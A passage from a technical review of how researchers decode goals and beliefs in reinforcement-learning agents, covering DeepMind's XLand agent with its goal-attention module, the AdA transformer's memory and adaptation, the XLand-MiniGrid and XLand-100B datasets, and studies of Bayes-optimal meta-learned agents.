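These results show that researchers can find and edit representations of future actions in a network that uses attention. But the researchers knew where to look because each token was a square, and they could use the best line of play to choose which squares to test. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that Maia-3's developers could make sense of some features only after seeing which squares activated them. AdA's tokens are timesteps, so researchers can't look for a future move by inspecting the token for a particular square.

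Chess also has fixed rules, and Leela receives the whole board at once. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned the network to ignore earlier positions, because inventing a plausible history for each corrupted board would have been much harder. Researchers cannot leave out the history when they study an agent that adapts from memory.

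## The first XLand agent: what its developers found in its activations

The maze agent and Leela each learned a single game, so they didn't need to be given a goal. In 2021 DeepMind trained an agent that receives a different goal for each task as part of its input. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes how DeepMind built the agent and what the developers found in its activations.

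This agent came before AdA and plays in XLand, an earlier version of AdA's environment. It is an LSTM rather than a transformer, and its developers judged it on how well it did on its first attempt at a new task. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) explains that AdA's environment, XLand 2.0, adds production rules, which replace some objects with others.

### Goals made of options

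An XLand task combines a world, a game and co-players. The world is a 3D landscape of floors and ramps, with objects and players in their starting positions. The game gives each player a goal, and the co-players are the policies that control the other players. The agent sees a small first-person image of the world, can pick up and carry objects, and has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player for three seconds. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of play.

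Every goal consists of *predicates*, which are statements about the world that are either true or false, such as "the black pyramid is near the yellow sphere". Four relations (near, on, see and hold) between objects, players and floors give 212 predicates. Predicates joined by "and" form an *option*, and options joined by "or" form the goal. The player earns a reward of 1 at every step at which at least one option is completely true:

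$$r_g(s) = \max_i \min_j \phi_{ij}(s)$$

Here $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 if predicate $j$ of option $i$ is true in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The goals in the test set had up to three options with up to three predicates each, which allows more than $10^{18}$ different goals. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the last of five generations trained on 3.4 million tasks.

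The final agent earned some reward in every test task that a human could solve, though a single rewarded step was enough to count.

Goals of this kind help interpretability researchers because they leave the agent a choice. Given "Put the pyramid near the sphere or on the orange floor", the agent can pursue either option. If researchers can tell from its activations which one it will pursue before it acts, the activations contain information about the pursued goal that isn't in the supplied goal.

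### How the network handles its goal

The LSTM turns the stream of images and body readings into a hidden state $h_t$, without receiving the goal. A second part of the network, the predicate predictor, uses $h_t$ to estimate which of the goal's predicates are currently true, and training corrects these estimates using the true state of the simulation.

The goal-attention module, or GOAT, then combines the hidden state, the predictions $p_t$ and the goal. Its attention picks out parts of the current hidden state that are relevant to the goal, whereas a transformer such as AdA attends to earlier timesteps. GOAT does this once for the full goal, $g_0$, and once for each option, $g_1$, $g_2$ and so on, with the same weights each time:

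$$\hat h^{[i]} = \text{GOAT}_{\text{unit}}(h_t, p_t, g_i), \qquad \hat v^{[i]} = f_V(\hat h^{[i]})$$

The number $\hat v^{[i]}$ is an estimate of the return the agent would get if it pursued only $g_i$ until the end of the episode. GOAT uses these values to mix the hidden states, and the policy chooses its action from the mixture:

$$\hat h = \sum_i \alpha_i \hat h^{[i]}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{\hat v^{[i]}/0.1}}{\sum_j e^{\hat v^{[j]}/0.1}}$$

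If one option has a value of 1.2 and the full goal a value of 1.0, the option's hidden state gets about 7.4 times as much weight as the full goal's ($e^{2} \approx 7.4$). The agent then acts roughly as if that option were its whole goal.

The design relies on the fact that, for an optimal policy, the full goal's value is at least that of its best option, because satisfying any option also satisfies the full goal. Stooke and colleagues call this *value consistency*, and because a trained agent's estimates can violate it, they added losses that pull the full goal's value and hidden state towards those of the mixture.

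GOAT seems to improve the agent's performance. With another part of the training method already removed, replacing GOAT with a simpler network lowered the score at the 10th percentile of tasks by about a further 30 per cent. But this comparison involved training a different agent, so we can't infer from it what the option values do in this one.

### A map of the activations

To see what the agent represents, Stooke and colleagues recorded activations from the LSTM, the goal-embedding module (which encodes the goal for GOAT) and GOAT's output while the agent played test tasks. They report 30,000 episodes in the main text but 3,000 in the appendix, with 60 timesteps from each. The smaller figure matches the 180,000 states they say they used.

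They then trained a *Kohonen network* for each of the three modules. Each network has 900 points, and each point has a position in activation space and a fixed position on a flat disc. For each recorded activation, the training procedure finds the nearest point in activation space and moves it, along with its neighbours on the disc, a little closer to that activation. This produces a map where neighbouring points tend to represent similar activations. The points are called Kohonen neurons, but they are not units of the agent's network.

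The procedure uses no labels, unlike a linear probe. Only afterwards did the researchers check, for each point, what share of the states nearest to it had some property, such as "the agent is holding an object". They classified a state as having the property if that share was at least some threshold $T$, and scored the classifier by its *balanced accuracy*:

$$\text{BAC} = \max_T \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right]$$

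$TP$ and $FN$ are the fractions of states with the property that the classifier labels correctly and incorrectly, and $TN$ and $FP$ are the same for states without it. Balancing matters when a property is rare. If the agent held an object in a tenth of all states, a classifier that always predicted "no" would be right 90 per cent of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5. The researchers counted a property as present in a module if the balanced accuracy was at least 0.8.

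A property passes this test only if it affects the overall arrangement of the activations, so passing is more impressive than being detected by a flexible probe, which can pick up faint traces. Failures are hard to interpret, because a linear probe might still read a property that accounts for little of the distance between activations. Stooke and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained network, so training may have contributed little to some of the passes.

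### Holding an object, and knowing when it has succeeded

The LSTM's map clearly showed whether the agent was holding an object and whether the episode was in its first half. GOAT's output also showed both, but the goal embedding showed neither. The finding about holding is weak, because the agent's input already includes a flag for it. The finding about time is more interesting, because the agent has no clock among its inputs and the LSTM must therefore keep track of time in some way.

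The main finding is that the agent's activations show whether it is in a rewarding state, although its policy receives neither current nor past rewards as input. The agent has to work out from what it has seen whether the objects are arranged as the goal requires. DeepMind said its agents "clearly recognise the reward states of their environment".

The agent's activations do represent whether it is being rewarded, which it can't observe directly, but the training method helped a lot. Reward in XLand is a simple function of the predicates, and the predictor is trained on the correct value of each relevant predicate. Once GOAT, the agent's goal-attention module, has accurate predictions and the goal, it only needs to combine them with "and" and "or". Training also uses a separate value estimate that receives the last reward, and one of the losses pulls that estimate and GOAT's own estimate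 towards each other. This encourages the rest of the network to infer the reward. The agent still has to recognise pyramids and spheres in an image, which is difficult, but the result doesn't show that an agent trained on reward alone would develop the same representation.

One episode suggests that the agent can recognise success without expecting reward. It had to place a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one without placing them near each other. It moved the cubes around for most of a minute, arrived at a correct arrangement, looked at it and stopped. Stooke and colleagues note that its value estimate and internal state did not look "content" by then. So either some other signal made it stop, or it stopped for reasons unrelated to success.

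### Predicates of the options it isn't pursuing

Stooke and colleagues also conclude that the agent keeps track of the predicates in the option it is following and mostly ignores those that belong only to other options. If so, we could identify the option it is following by checking which predicates the network represents well.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The property the developers call "knows entire state" is true when the predictor gets every predicate in the goal right. None of the three maps separated the states where this was true from those where it was false. But this tests whether the activations reflect the predictor's mistakes, and a network could represent every predicate fairly well without representing when it is wrong about one. If it did represent its mistakes, it could probably correct them.

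For comparison, the researchers tested a property they call "rewarding state and knows it", which requires the agent to be in a rewarding state and its predictor to be right about every predicate in the satisfied option. This property passed, but if the predictor is usually right in rewarding states, the property is almost the same as being in a rewarding state, which the map already showed. The two tests therefore differ in more than whether the agent is pursuing the option. A more direct test would be to train a probe on the truth of each predicate and compare its accuracy when the agent is pursuing the option containing that predicate with its accuracy when the agent is pursuing another option.

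The goal embedding's map showed whether the goal had one option or several, but GOAT's output did not, which the researchers take to mean that later processing doesn't need this information. The supplied goal includes the number of options, so finding it in the embedding is unsurprising. The embedding also showed whether one predicate or several had to change before the agent could earn reward. Some of this information could come from the goal alone, since a goal with a single predicate never needs more than one change.

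### The yellow sphere

The best evidence that the agent pursues a goal is an episode in which it changes course. The agent can meet its goal in three ways, including putting the black pyramid near the yellow sphere or on the orange floor. It starts with the pyramid and the orange floor in view and the sphere behind it.

At first the value of the full goal is closest to the value of the orange-floor option. About 2.5 seconds in, the agent sees the yellow sphere. The value of the sphere option rises sharply, and the value of the full goal rises to match it. The agent then takes the pyramid to the sphere instead of the orange floor. Stooke and colleagues describe this as "hinting at intentional decisions" about which option to satisfy. DeepMind was more guarded about the agent's behaviour in general, saying that intentionality was difficult to pinpoint and that behaviours often looked accidental,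 even though they occurred consistently.

The option values in this episode seem to show which option the agent is about to pursue, and nobody had to train a probe to find them. GOAT also uses these values to mix the hidden states that determine the action, so the agent may have gone to the sphere because the sphere option's value rose.

The details of GOAT make that less certain. When the full goal has the highest value, its own hidden state gets the largest weight in the mixture. In the trained agent, the full goal had the highest value about 90 per cent of the time, on average, for goals with two or three options, and it did in the yellow-sphere episode too. The full goal's hidden state therefore carried the most weight in that episode, and the agent may have chosen the sphere in the computation that produced that state, which the researchers did not analyse. The sphere option could still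 have had a substantial share of the mixture once its value was nearly as high as the full goal's. But its value may also have risen alongside the decision without doing much to cause it.

The episode is also a single example chosen by the researchers. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents, and one well-chosen episode can't substitute for one. A count over many episodes would be more convincing. It could, for instance, measure how often the agent goes on to satisfy the option with the highest value, and how many seconds in advance the values predict this.

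The value estimates predict how much reward will follow, but they don't show that the agent represents the steps that would lead to it. In another episode, the agent needed to reach a purple pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp. It threw objects around until a slab landed partly on the upper floor, froze the slab in place and climbed it. Its value estimate jumped once the pyramid and the makeshift ramp were in view. This looks more like recognising a route than planning one, although the agent froze the slab before its value estimate jumped. In a task with a chasm, the agent needed to build a ramp first, but it fell in and couldn't get out. The developers suggest that it assumed it could not get trapped, since no training world had a region the agent couldn't escape.

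### Changing the goal halfway through

During training, the goal never changed within an episode. To see what would happen if it did, Stooke and colleagues ran the agent on 500 test tasks with single-predicate goals, making each episode one and a half times the usual length. They changed the goal after 450 steps and measured the agent's score over the remaining 900. The co-players stood still throughout.

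The agent scored almost the same as an agent whose memory the researchers had wiped when the goal changed. An agent that had stored its first goal in memory and kept pursuing it would have done worse. This is good behavioural evidence that the agent pursues the goal it is currently given, at least for simple goals.

The architecture makes this result much less surprising. The LSTM never receives the goal, and GOAT has no memory of its own, so GOAT works only with the new goal as soon as the input changes. Traces of the old goal could survive in the LSTM, because what the agent saw during the first 450 steps depended on where it went while pursuing that goal, but the network has no dedicated place to store a goal. Stooke and colleagues say that GOAT's placement is arguably what lets the agent cope with a new goal. We shouldn't expect the same result from a network that mixes the goal into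 its memory at every step.

The agent apparently did no better with its memory intact than with it wiped. It had already spent 450 steps in the world, half a normal episode, so knowing where things were might have helped. Either it retained little that was useful for a new goal, or its old memories helped about as much as they hurt.

The test also can't reveal a mismatch like the one between cheese and corner in the maze, because the researchers drew its tasks from the general test set rather than designing them to expose such a mismatch.

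### The missing edits

Changing the supplied goal is an intervention on the agent's input. The researchers did not edit the activations inside the network in any of these analyses, whereas Mini and colleagues did so to send the mouse to a false cheese location. The Kohonen maps and the option values therefore count as decoding, even though GOAT's design guarantees that its values have some route to the action.

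GOAT would make such edits unusually easy. In the yellow-sphere episode, a researcher could raise the value of the orange-floor option well above the rest and see whether the agent carried the pyramid to the orange floor instead. If it did so competently, the values must help determine which option it pursues. The researcher could also set the prediction for "the black pyramid is near the yellow sphere" to true while the two were still far apart. An agent that relied on this prediction should stop early, as though it had succeeded. If it carried on, it must be judging its success directly from the hidden state.

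A researcher can specify these edits in advance because the designers gave the agent a separate value for each option and a separate prediction for each predicate. In a network without those parts, a researcher would first have to find out whether it computes anything like these values and predictions.

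## AdA: a large transformer that adapts through memory

DeepMind presented AdA in 2023, and Hoppmann and Scholz still use it in their 2026 survey to represent large generalist agents trained by meta-RL. AdA encodes its goal in much the same way as the 2021 agent, but then feeds the goal into a large transformer along with everything else it observes. It has no option values or predicate predictions.

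### Rules the agent has to discover

AdA plays in XLand 2.0, which keeps the 3D worlds and first-person view of the earlier environment but has simpler goals. Each goal is a single predicate, such as "hold a black cube", or its negation. Goals no longer contain "or", so researchers can't watch the agent choose between options, as they could in the yellow-sphere episode.

The difficulty comes from the production rules, each of which has a condition and a list of objects to create. Suppose the condition is that a yellow sphere is near a black cube, and the list contains a purple pyramid. When the agent brings the sphere and cube within a metre of each other, both disappear and the pyramid appears.

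A program generates each task by picking a goal at random and building a chain of one to four rules that the agent has to trigger to get the objects it needs. It then adds up to ten distractor objects and some dead-end rules, which use up objects without producing anything useful and can make the task impossible for the rest of the trial. Finally, it chooses at random what to hide from the agent. It may hide a whole rule, so the agent knows only that the rule exists. It may instead hide one object wherever that object appears in the rules, or hide the relation in a condition, so the agent knows which two objects matter but not whether they have to touch.

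The supplied goal therefore describes only the end of the task. If the agent has to hold a black cube and no black cube exists yet, it must first bring about other outcomes, which the environment doesn't specify when the rules are hidden. This helps researchers because a probe that detects such an intermediate goal can't just be picking up the goal description, so it would have found something the agent worked out.

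During training, each episode gives the agent one to six trials at the same task. A trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, depending on the task. The environment then puts every object back where it started and turns the agent to face a random direction, but the agent keeps its memory, so it can carry over what it learned about the rules and the layout of the world.

### One token for each timestep

The simulation runs at 30 frames per second and AdA receives every fourth frame, so a trial has 75 to 300 timesteps. At each timestep, the network turns everything the agent observes into a single vector, which the transformer takes as one token.

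*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes how AdA processes its inputs. A convolutional network reduces the 72×96-pixel image to 256 numbers. Other small networks reduce the goal to 8 numbers and the production rules to 256. Another network merges these with the last action, the last reward, information about any object the agent is holding, and the time and number of trials left.

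In the single-player version of AdA, the Transformer-XL has 169 million of the agent's 353 million parameters. In the two-player version, which DeepMind trained on a mixture of single-player and cooperative tasks, it has 265 million of 533 million. The Transformer-XL has six layers in both versions, compared with Leela's fifteen.

The network merges each timestep's inputs into one token before the first attention layer, so finding which token matters can show researchers which moment matters but not which place. For the agent to return to the yellow sphere, its activations must encode the sphere's location somewhere. Researchers can't tell from the design where in the activations to find it, or whether the network records the location relative to the agent's body or to the world.

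Unlike the 2021 agent's policy, AdA receives the last reward in every token, so a probe for rewarding states could read the reward directly from the input. Every token also contains the goal. If the goal changed halfway through an episode, as in the test of the 2021 agent, AdA's memory would still hold hundreds of tokens containing the old goal. AdA's developers don't report testing such a change.

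### How far back the memory reaches

AdA's Transformer-XL caches the inputs to each attention layer from the previous 300 timesteps. The first layer can therefore use information from up to 300 steps ago. The second layer attends to activations that the first layer has already processed, and the oldest of these contain information from another 300 steps back. With $M$ cached steps and $L$ layers, the furthest the network can reach is

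$$M \times L = 300 \times 6 = 1{,}800 \text{ timesteps}$$

That is four minutes of play, or six trials of the maximum length, which is also the longest episode in training.

However, only the most recent 300 steps are directly available. Older information has to pass through the activations of intermediate timesteps. If the agent saw a rule take effect 1,000 steps ago, that information needs at least four hops, so it can't reach the current token before the output of the fourth layer. Information from more than 1,500 steps ago arrives only in the sixth layer, after which no attention layers are left to process it.

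A probe on an early layer of AdA therefore can't directly detect a discovery the agent made several trials ago, though it may detect it indirectly if the agent's recent movements reflect that discovery. Erasing the tokens from the moment of discovery may also have no effect, because later tokens may already hold the information.

Longer caches helped even when the whole episode fitted within the theoretical reach. Scores on five-trial episodes, which last at most 1,500 steps, kept improving as the developers raised the reach from 1,800 to 4,200 steps. They conclude that the network can use activations it attends to directly more easily than information relayed through other activations.

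### Training on 25 billion tasks

DeepMind combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, each consisting of a goal and a set of rules, to make a pool of 25 billion tasks. Most tasks in such a pool are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. The training procedure therefore kept an archive of tasks on which the agent still predicted its own return poorly in the final trial, and trained the agent on those. An agent trained on tasks drawn uniformly at random from the pool did much worse.

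For the first four billion steps, AdA also learned to match the action probabilities of a smaller agent with a 23-million-parameter transformer. Without this teacher, the largest version performed worse than a small one. Training the single-player AdA took about five weeks on 64 of Google's TPU chips, including a week for the teacher, and its performance was still improving when training ended.

Size may be less of an obstacle to interpretability than these figures suggest. The developers ran many of their comparisons on a version with 76 million total parameters, which also adapts. This version is smaller than the 109-million-parameter Leela network in which Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead.

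### Half a second of foresight

The algorithm that trained AdA, called Muesli, makes one kind of evidence for planning almost worthless. After the transformer has processed the current timestep $t$, its output initialises a small LSTM, which runs forward for four more steps. At each step $i$ from 0 to 4, this LSTM predicts the reward $\hat r_i$, the value $\hat v_i$ and the probabilities of the agent's actions $\hat\pi_i$. Training minimises three errors:

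$$\sum_{i=0}^{4} (\hat r_i^t - r_{t+i})^2, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{4} (\hat v_i^t - G_{t+i})^2, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{4} \text{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{target}}^{t+i} \,\|\, \hat\pi_i^t\right)$$

Here $r_{t+i}$ is the reward the agent received, $G_{t+i}$ is an estimate of its return from that step onwards, and $\pi_{\text{target}}$ is a version of the current policy that gives more probability to actions that turned out better than expected. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

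Training penalises the transformer unless its output contains information about the agent's next four steps, which take just over half a second at 7.5 steps per second. If a probe predicted AdA's action four steps from now with 95 per cent accuracy, it would show that training had worked, but not that AdA had considered several possible actions and picked one. An agent walking forwards will usually still be walking forwards half a second later anyway.

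The value estimate covers a longer period, but a probe that predicts whether the trial will go well is no better evidence, for the same reason as with the 2021 agent's value estimates.

Evidence of planning would have to concern something the network isn't directly trained to predict, such as which two objects the agent will combine ten seconds later. The developers call their method model-based, but they use the LSTM's predictions for training and don't describe searching through them when the agent acts. If AdA plans the course of a trial, the transformer has to do the planning, either within its six layers or over many timesteps by storing intermediate results in memory.

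### What changes from trial to trial

The main evidence that AdA adapts comes from 1,000 test tasks whose games it had never seen. The developers gave it 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 13 trials and recorded its score in the last one, relative to the best reward of a copy of AdA fine-tuned on the test tasks. More trials led to a higher score on over 80 per cent of the tasks. With one trial, AdA did as well as an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt did not make its first attempt worse.

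To see how AdA adapts, the developers also wrote tasks by hand. In Wrong Pair Disappears, the agent has to hold a black cube, but there isn't one at the start. Of the two hidden rules, one creates the cube and the other destroys objects the agent needs to make it. The world also has drops that the agent can't climb back up. With one or two trials, AdA tries different combinations of objects and comes across either the solution or the dead end. In later trials it collects the right objects more efficiently, and by the eighth its score is close to that of the fine-tuned copy.

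The developers call the early behaviour "structured hypothesis-driven exploration". This is a fair description of what the agent visibly does, but a much simpler procedure could produce the same behaviour. The agent could try pairs of objects it hasn't tried yet, then repeat whatever came before the reward. It would need to remember which pairs it had tried, but not to represent hypotheses about the rules or predict what would happen. We can't tell from videos of the agent which of these it is doing.

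The comparison with humans leaves the same question open. The developers recruited 100 people, trained them on 23 practice tasks, and tested them on 30 of the hand-written tasks. Each person played a given task with only one setting for the number of trials, because the developers couldn't wipe a player's memory to test another. AdA's median score rose with the number of trials at least as steeply as the humans' did, which is the basis for the claim that it adapts on a human timescale. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores.

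Humans solved a task called Spacer Tool, but AdA couldn't. The player must use a third object to push two others together, because the player's touch would destroy them. Using an object as a tool is extremely rare in XLand, so AdA's ability to adapt seems to depend heavily on the kinds of problems it was trained on.

### What the memory contributes

The developers compared the Transformer-XL with a GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM, in agents of equal total size. The agent with the plain GRU failed to adapt. When they let the GRU attend to 64 of its own past activations, saved every eighth step, it reached most of the transformer's performance.

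That suggests AdA needs access to individual moments from its past, and that a researcher should examine the cached activations as well as the current ones. But the experiment compares agents after training, and the GRU might have had room for the information without learning to store it. Wang and colleagues' small LSTM did adapt, but it only had to track two arms, whereas AdA has to remember objects, rules and places in a 3D world.

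The demonstration experiments come closest to an intervention on AdA's memory. A fine-tuned agent controlled the body for the first trial while AdA received its usual observations, and then AdA took over. AdA had never trained with demonstrations, but seeing one raised its score for every number of trials. It still scored below the demonstrator. AdA's weights were the same with and without a demonstration, so the difference must come from what it remembered.

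After the demonstration, AdA usually triggered the right rules immediately if the solution involved only one or two. With three or more, it tended to remember only some of them and went back to exploring. In a task where many objects stand close together, it knocked some of them out of place, and the demonstration was then of little use. This is weak evidence that AdA partly copies what it saw, since an agent that had learned the rules should cope with displaced objects better than one that had learned a route. But the task also requires five rules, so AdA may have failed because it forgot some of them.

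Another result is evidence against long-range planning. AdA's input includes the number of trials remaining. An agent that planned across a whole episode might give up some reward in the first of eight trials to learn more about the task, as Wang and colleagues' agent did when it pulled the informative arm. But AdA's first-trial scores were almost identical whether it had one trial or eight. The developers suggest that exploring more may not increase total reward in XLand, or that training discouraged it by rewarding every trial and discounting later rewards.

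### The black cube or the left turn

An appendix reports a small result that matters more for the question of goals than any of the headline scores. It comes from two of the hand-written tasks, which share the same world. A path to the left leads to a black cube, and a path to the right leads to a yellow one. The goal is the black cube in one task and the yellow cube in the other. The agent can see the goal cube from its starting point, but not from where the paths divide.

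AdA did worse when the goal was the yellow cube, at least with only a few trials. It tended to go to the black cube, which is a dead end in that task. The developers suggest that training gave it a bias either towards black cubes or towards objects on its left, but these two tasks can't show which.

This resembles the maze agent's choice between the cheese and the corner. AdA's behaviour doesn't match the goal it was given, and either colour or direction could explain it. Swapping the cubes would show whether AdA follows colour, by going right to the black cube, or direction, by going left to the yellow one.

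AdA may not have been pursuing the black cube. It may have lost track of the yellow cube once it was out of sight and gone left by default. After a demonstration, it went to the yellow cube in its next trial, so memory of one trial was enough to override the bias, whatever it was. The case is useful because the agent's choice changed while the world and the supplied goal stayed the same. A researcher with access to AdA could compare its activations at the fork before and after the demonstration.

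### Nobody outside DeepMind can simply open it up

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* does not include that comparison or any other analysis of AdA's activations. The appendices describe the architecture, the training, the amount of computation and the agent's score on each task, but contain no probes, attention maps or edits. DeepMind's earlier XLand paper did map its agent's activations. The developers may have studied AdA's internals without publishing the results, and others may have studied them since the paper came out in 2023.

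Outside researchers would struggle to fill the gap. The paper announces no release of the weights, and *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) notes that XLand is not publicly available. Without the environment, even a lab that could afford five weeks on 64 TPUs could not reproduce the training.

Nikulin and colleagues built an open substitute, XLand-MiniGrid, which replaces the 3D world with a grid of rooms but keeps the production rules, distractors and dead ends. The agent sees only a small patch of coloured tiles around it. The environment comes with sets of up to three million tasks, some with as many as eighteen rules. It runs directly on graphics processors, so one processor can train a simple agent on about a million steps per second.

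Three differences from XLand 2.0 matter for a study of goals. By default, the agent doesn't receive the goal or the rules, so researchers have no supplied goal to compare with the one it pursues. Nikulin and colleagues tried switching this information on, but their agent scored close to zero on the hardest fifth of new tasks. The environment also moves the objects at every reset, whereas XLand 2.0 puts them back in the same places, so an agent can use its memory of one trial to learn the rules but not where things are. Finally, the world is a grid seen from above, so the agent avoids most of the work of recognising objects and remembering a 3D space, which may be a large part of what AdA's network does.

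The agents that come with XLand-MiniGrid are GRUs, the type of network that failed to adapt in AdA's environment. They earn reward in XLand-MiniGrid, but even after a trillion training steps their performance on the most varied set of tasks was well short of optimal. They also did much worse on types of goal that Nikulin and colleagues had left out of training.

Researchers who want a transformer can instead train one on a dataset. For *XLand-100B*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) trained GRU agents separately on almost 29,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks and recorded about 113 billion steps of their learning. This took 50,000 GPU hours, and they released the data and code. Algorithm Distillation trains a transformer to predict the next action in these records. Because each record shows an agent improving at its task, a transformer that predicts it well should also improve as its context fills,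 without changes to its weights.

The transformer did improve with repeated attempts, but slowly. On a simpler companion dataset, its average return on new tasks rose from about 0.28 to 0.4 over 500 attempts. By contrast, much of AdA's improvement comes between its first and second attempts. The transformer struggled on tasks with many rules, even tasks from its own training data. A second method, which trains a transformer to predict the best action from any sample of experience with the task, failed even on the simplest tasks.

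These transformers also had different training objectives. AdA was rewarded for achieving goals, while Algorithm Distillation trains a transformer to predict what a learning agent would do next, including its mistakes. A goal found inside a transformer trained this way might therefore be the transformer's estimate of that agent's goal. To study goals that a transformer itself pursues, it would be safer to train a small one in XLand-MiniGrid by reinforcement learning, with the goal switched on.

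## Recurrent meta-learned agents: belief states and single neurons

Researchers have examined the memories of several meta-learned agents smaller than AdA. In the simplest tasks, they could calculate what an ideal memory would contain and compare it with what the network had learned.

### What an ideal memory would hold

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, treat the identity of the current task as a hidden part of the world's state. All the tasks then become one problem that the agent can only partly observe, and its best action depends only on its belief state, which gives a probability $b(s)$ to each possible state $s$. After the agent takes action $a$, observes $o$ and receives reward $r$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

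$$b'(s') = \eta \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, P(o \mid a, s')\, P(r \mid s, a, s')\, b(s)$$

The constant $\eta$ makes the probabilities sum to one. An agent that always takes the best action given these beliefs is *Bayes-optimal*, meaning that no agent without extra information about the task could earn more reward on average.

The two-armed bandit described earlier had only two possible tasks. Suppose instead that a program draws each arm's payout probability separately, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The belief about an arm is then a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which both start at 1. A payout adds 1 to $\alpha$, a failure adds 1 to $\beta$, and the probability that the next pull pays is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$.

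| Pull | Left arm $(\alpha, \beta)$ | Right arm $(\alpha, \beta)$ | Chance that left pays | Chance that right pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Left, pays | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Left, fails | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Right, fails | (2, 2) | (1, 2) | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Left, pays | (3, 2) | (1, 2) | 0.60 | 0.33 |

These four counts are all the agent needs to remember, however long it plays. The order of the results makes no difference.

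To choose well, the agent's memory must record how much evidence it has for each arm, as well as the arm's estimated chance of a payout. Suppose the agent has pulled the left arm 18 times and won 9 times, has never tried the right arm, and has two pulls remaining. It estimates a 0.5 chance of a payout from each arm. If it tries the right arm and wins, its estimate for that arm rises to 2/3, and if it loses, it can go back to the left. Its expected total is $0.5 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.5 \times 0.5 \approx 1.08$. Starting with the left arm gives only $0.5 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{11}{21} + 0.5 \times 0.5 \approx 1.01$, because one more result hardly changes an estimate based on 18 pulls. The agent should therefore try the right arm first, but it can't work this out from the two estimates alone because they are equal.

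### Comparing a network with the exact solution

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether trained networks have memories like this. It used fourteen tasks with known exact solutions and trained ten LSTMs on each, in episodes of 20 steps. Four of the tasks were two-armed bandits, including the one above. The other ten were prediction tasks, such as predicting the flips of a coin with an unknown bias.

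The networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agent. The researchers compared the two agents' probabilities directly on the prediction tasks, but compared rewards on the bandits because several policies can be optimal there.

Similar behaviour doesn't guarantee similar memories, so they also tested whether each agent could *simulate* the other. They gave both agents the same input sequence and trained a small network, $\phi$, to translate one agent's memory states into the other's. They then measured how far the translated states were from the real ones, and how much the output changed when it was computed from a translated state.

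Translating the LSTM's memory into the exact agent's worked well on both measures. With only this translated memory, the exact agent could take over partway through an episode and act much as the LSTM would have.

The reverse translation was less successful. When the researchers wrote translated states into the LSTM's memory, its output on some tasks differed noticeably from the exact agent's. This test is the closest the study comes to a causal intervention, because it changed the memory the network was acting on. The researchers suspect that it failed because the LSTM remembers more than it needs to. The exact agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but the LSTM may be in two different ones, and the exact agent's state doesn't determine which one $\phi$ should produce. The way the researchers wrote to the memory may also have contributed. A bandit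 LSTM's memory has 512 numbers, and they set only its few main directions of variation from the translation, leaving the others at their average values. The result could be a state that the network never normally reaches.

The study also supports Belinkov's warning about probes and random networks. On the bandits, $\phi$ often recovered the exact belief from the states of untrained LSTMs about as accurately as from those of trained ones. A large random network tends to reach a different state after each history, so a flexible enough $\phi$ can compute the win and loss counts itself.

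### Near-perfect play with an untidy memory

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on six kinds of task. In one, the agent chooses between a door that hides treasure and a door that hides a tiger, and can give up a small reward to listen for an unreliable clue. In some versions, the tiger moves.

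Standard meta-RL agents came close to the best possible return on most of the tasks, but their recurrent memories didn't match the minimal belief state. Kuo and colleagues also trained agents to predict the next observation and reward, and gave the policy only the output of a narrow layer shaped by this training. That layer matched the exact belief much better. A narrow layer of the same size in a standard agent didn't match it as well, so the improvement came from learning to predict, not just from the layer's size. But even in the predictive agents, the recurrent layer just before the narrow one matched the belief poorly, so a researcher who examined only the recurrent layer would have missed the compact belief one layer later.

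The difference in memory sometimes affected performance. Kuo and colleagues used a harder version of Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit, in which one arm reveals which of the others is valuable. The standard agent learned to pull the informative arm first but didn't consistently use that information, whereas the predictive agent did. The predictive agent also scored higher in the moving-tiger task when the clues were more reliable than in training, at about −16 compared with −26 for the standard agent.

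AdA is also trained to make predictions, but it predicts rewards, values and its own actions rather than observations. Kuo and colleagues' results are therefore only weak evidence that AdA has a compact belief, and they don't show which layer would hold it.

### What Alver and Precup's agents had to remember

Alver and Precup tested the belief-state account by comparing the performance of two agents, without looking at activations. One was an ordinary meta-RL agent. They wiped the other agent's memory after every attempt, but told it the task's identity from the second attempt onwards. They reasoned that if the two performed equally well, the ordinary agent must be carrying a belief about the task's identity from one attempt to the next.

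The two agents performed equally well in both environments. In a bandit where one arm always gives a reward and the other never does, both averaged 9.5 rewards in ten pulls, the highest possible average because the first pull is a guess. In a corridor with a goal at one end, both searched for the goal on the first attempt and went straight to it on the second.

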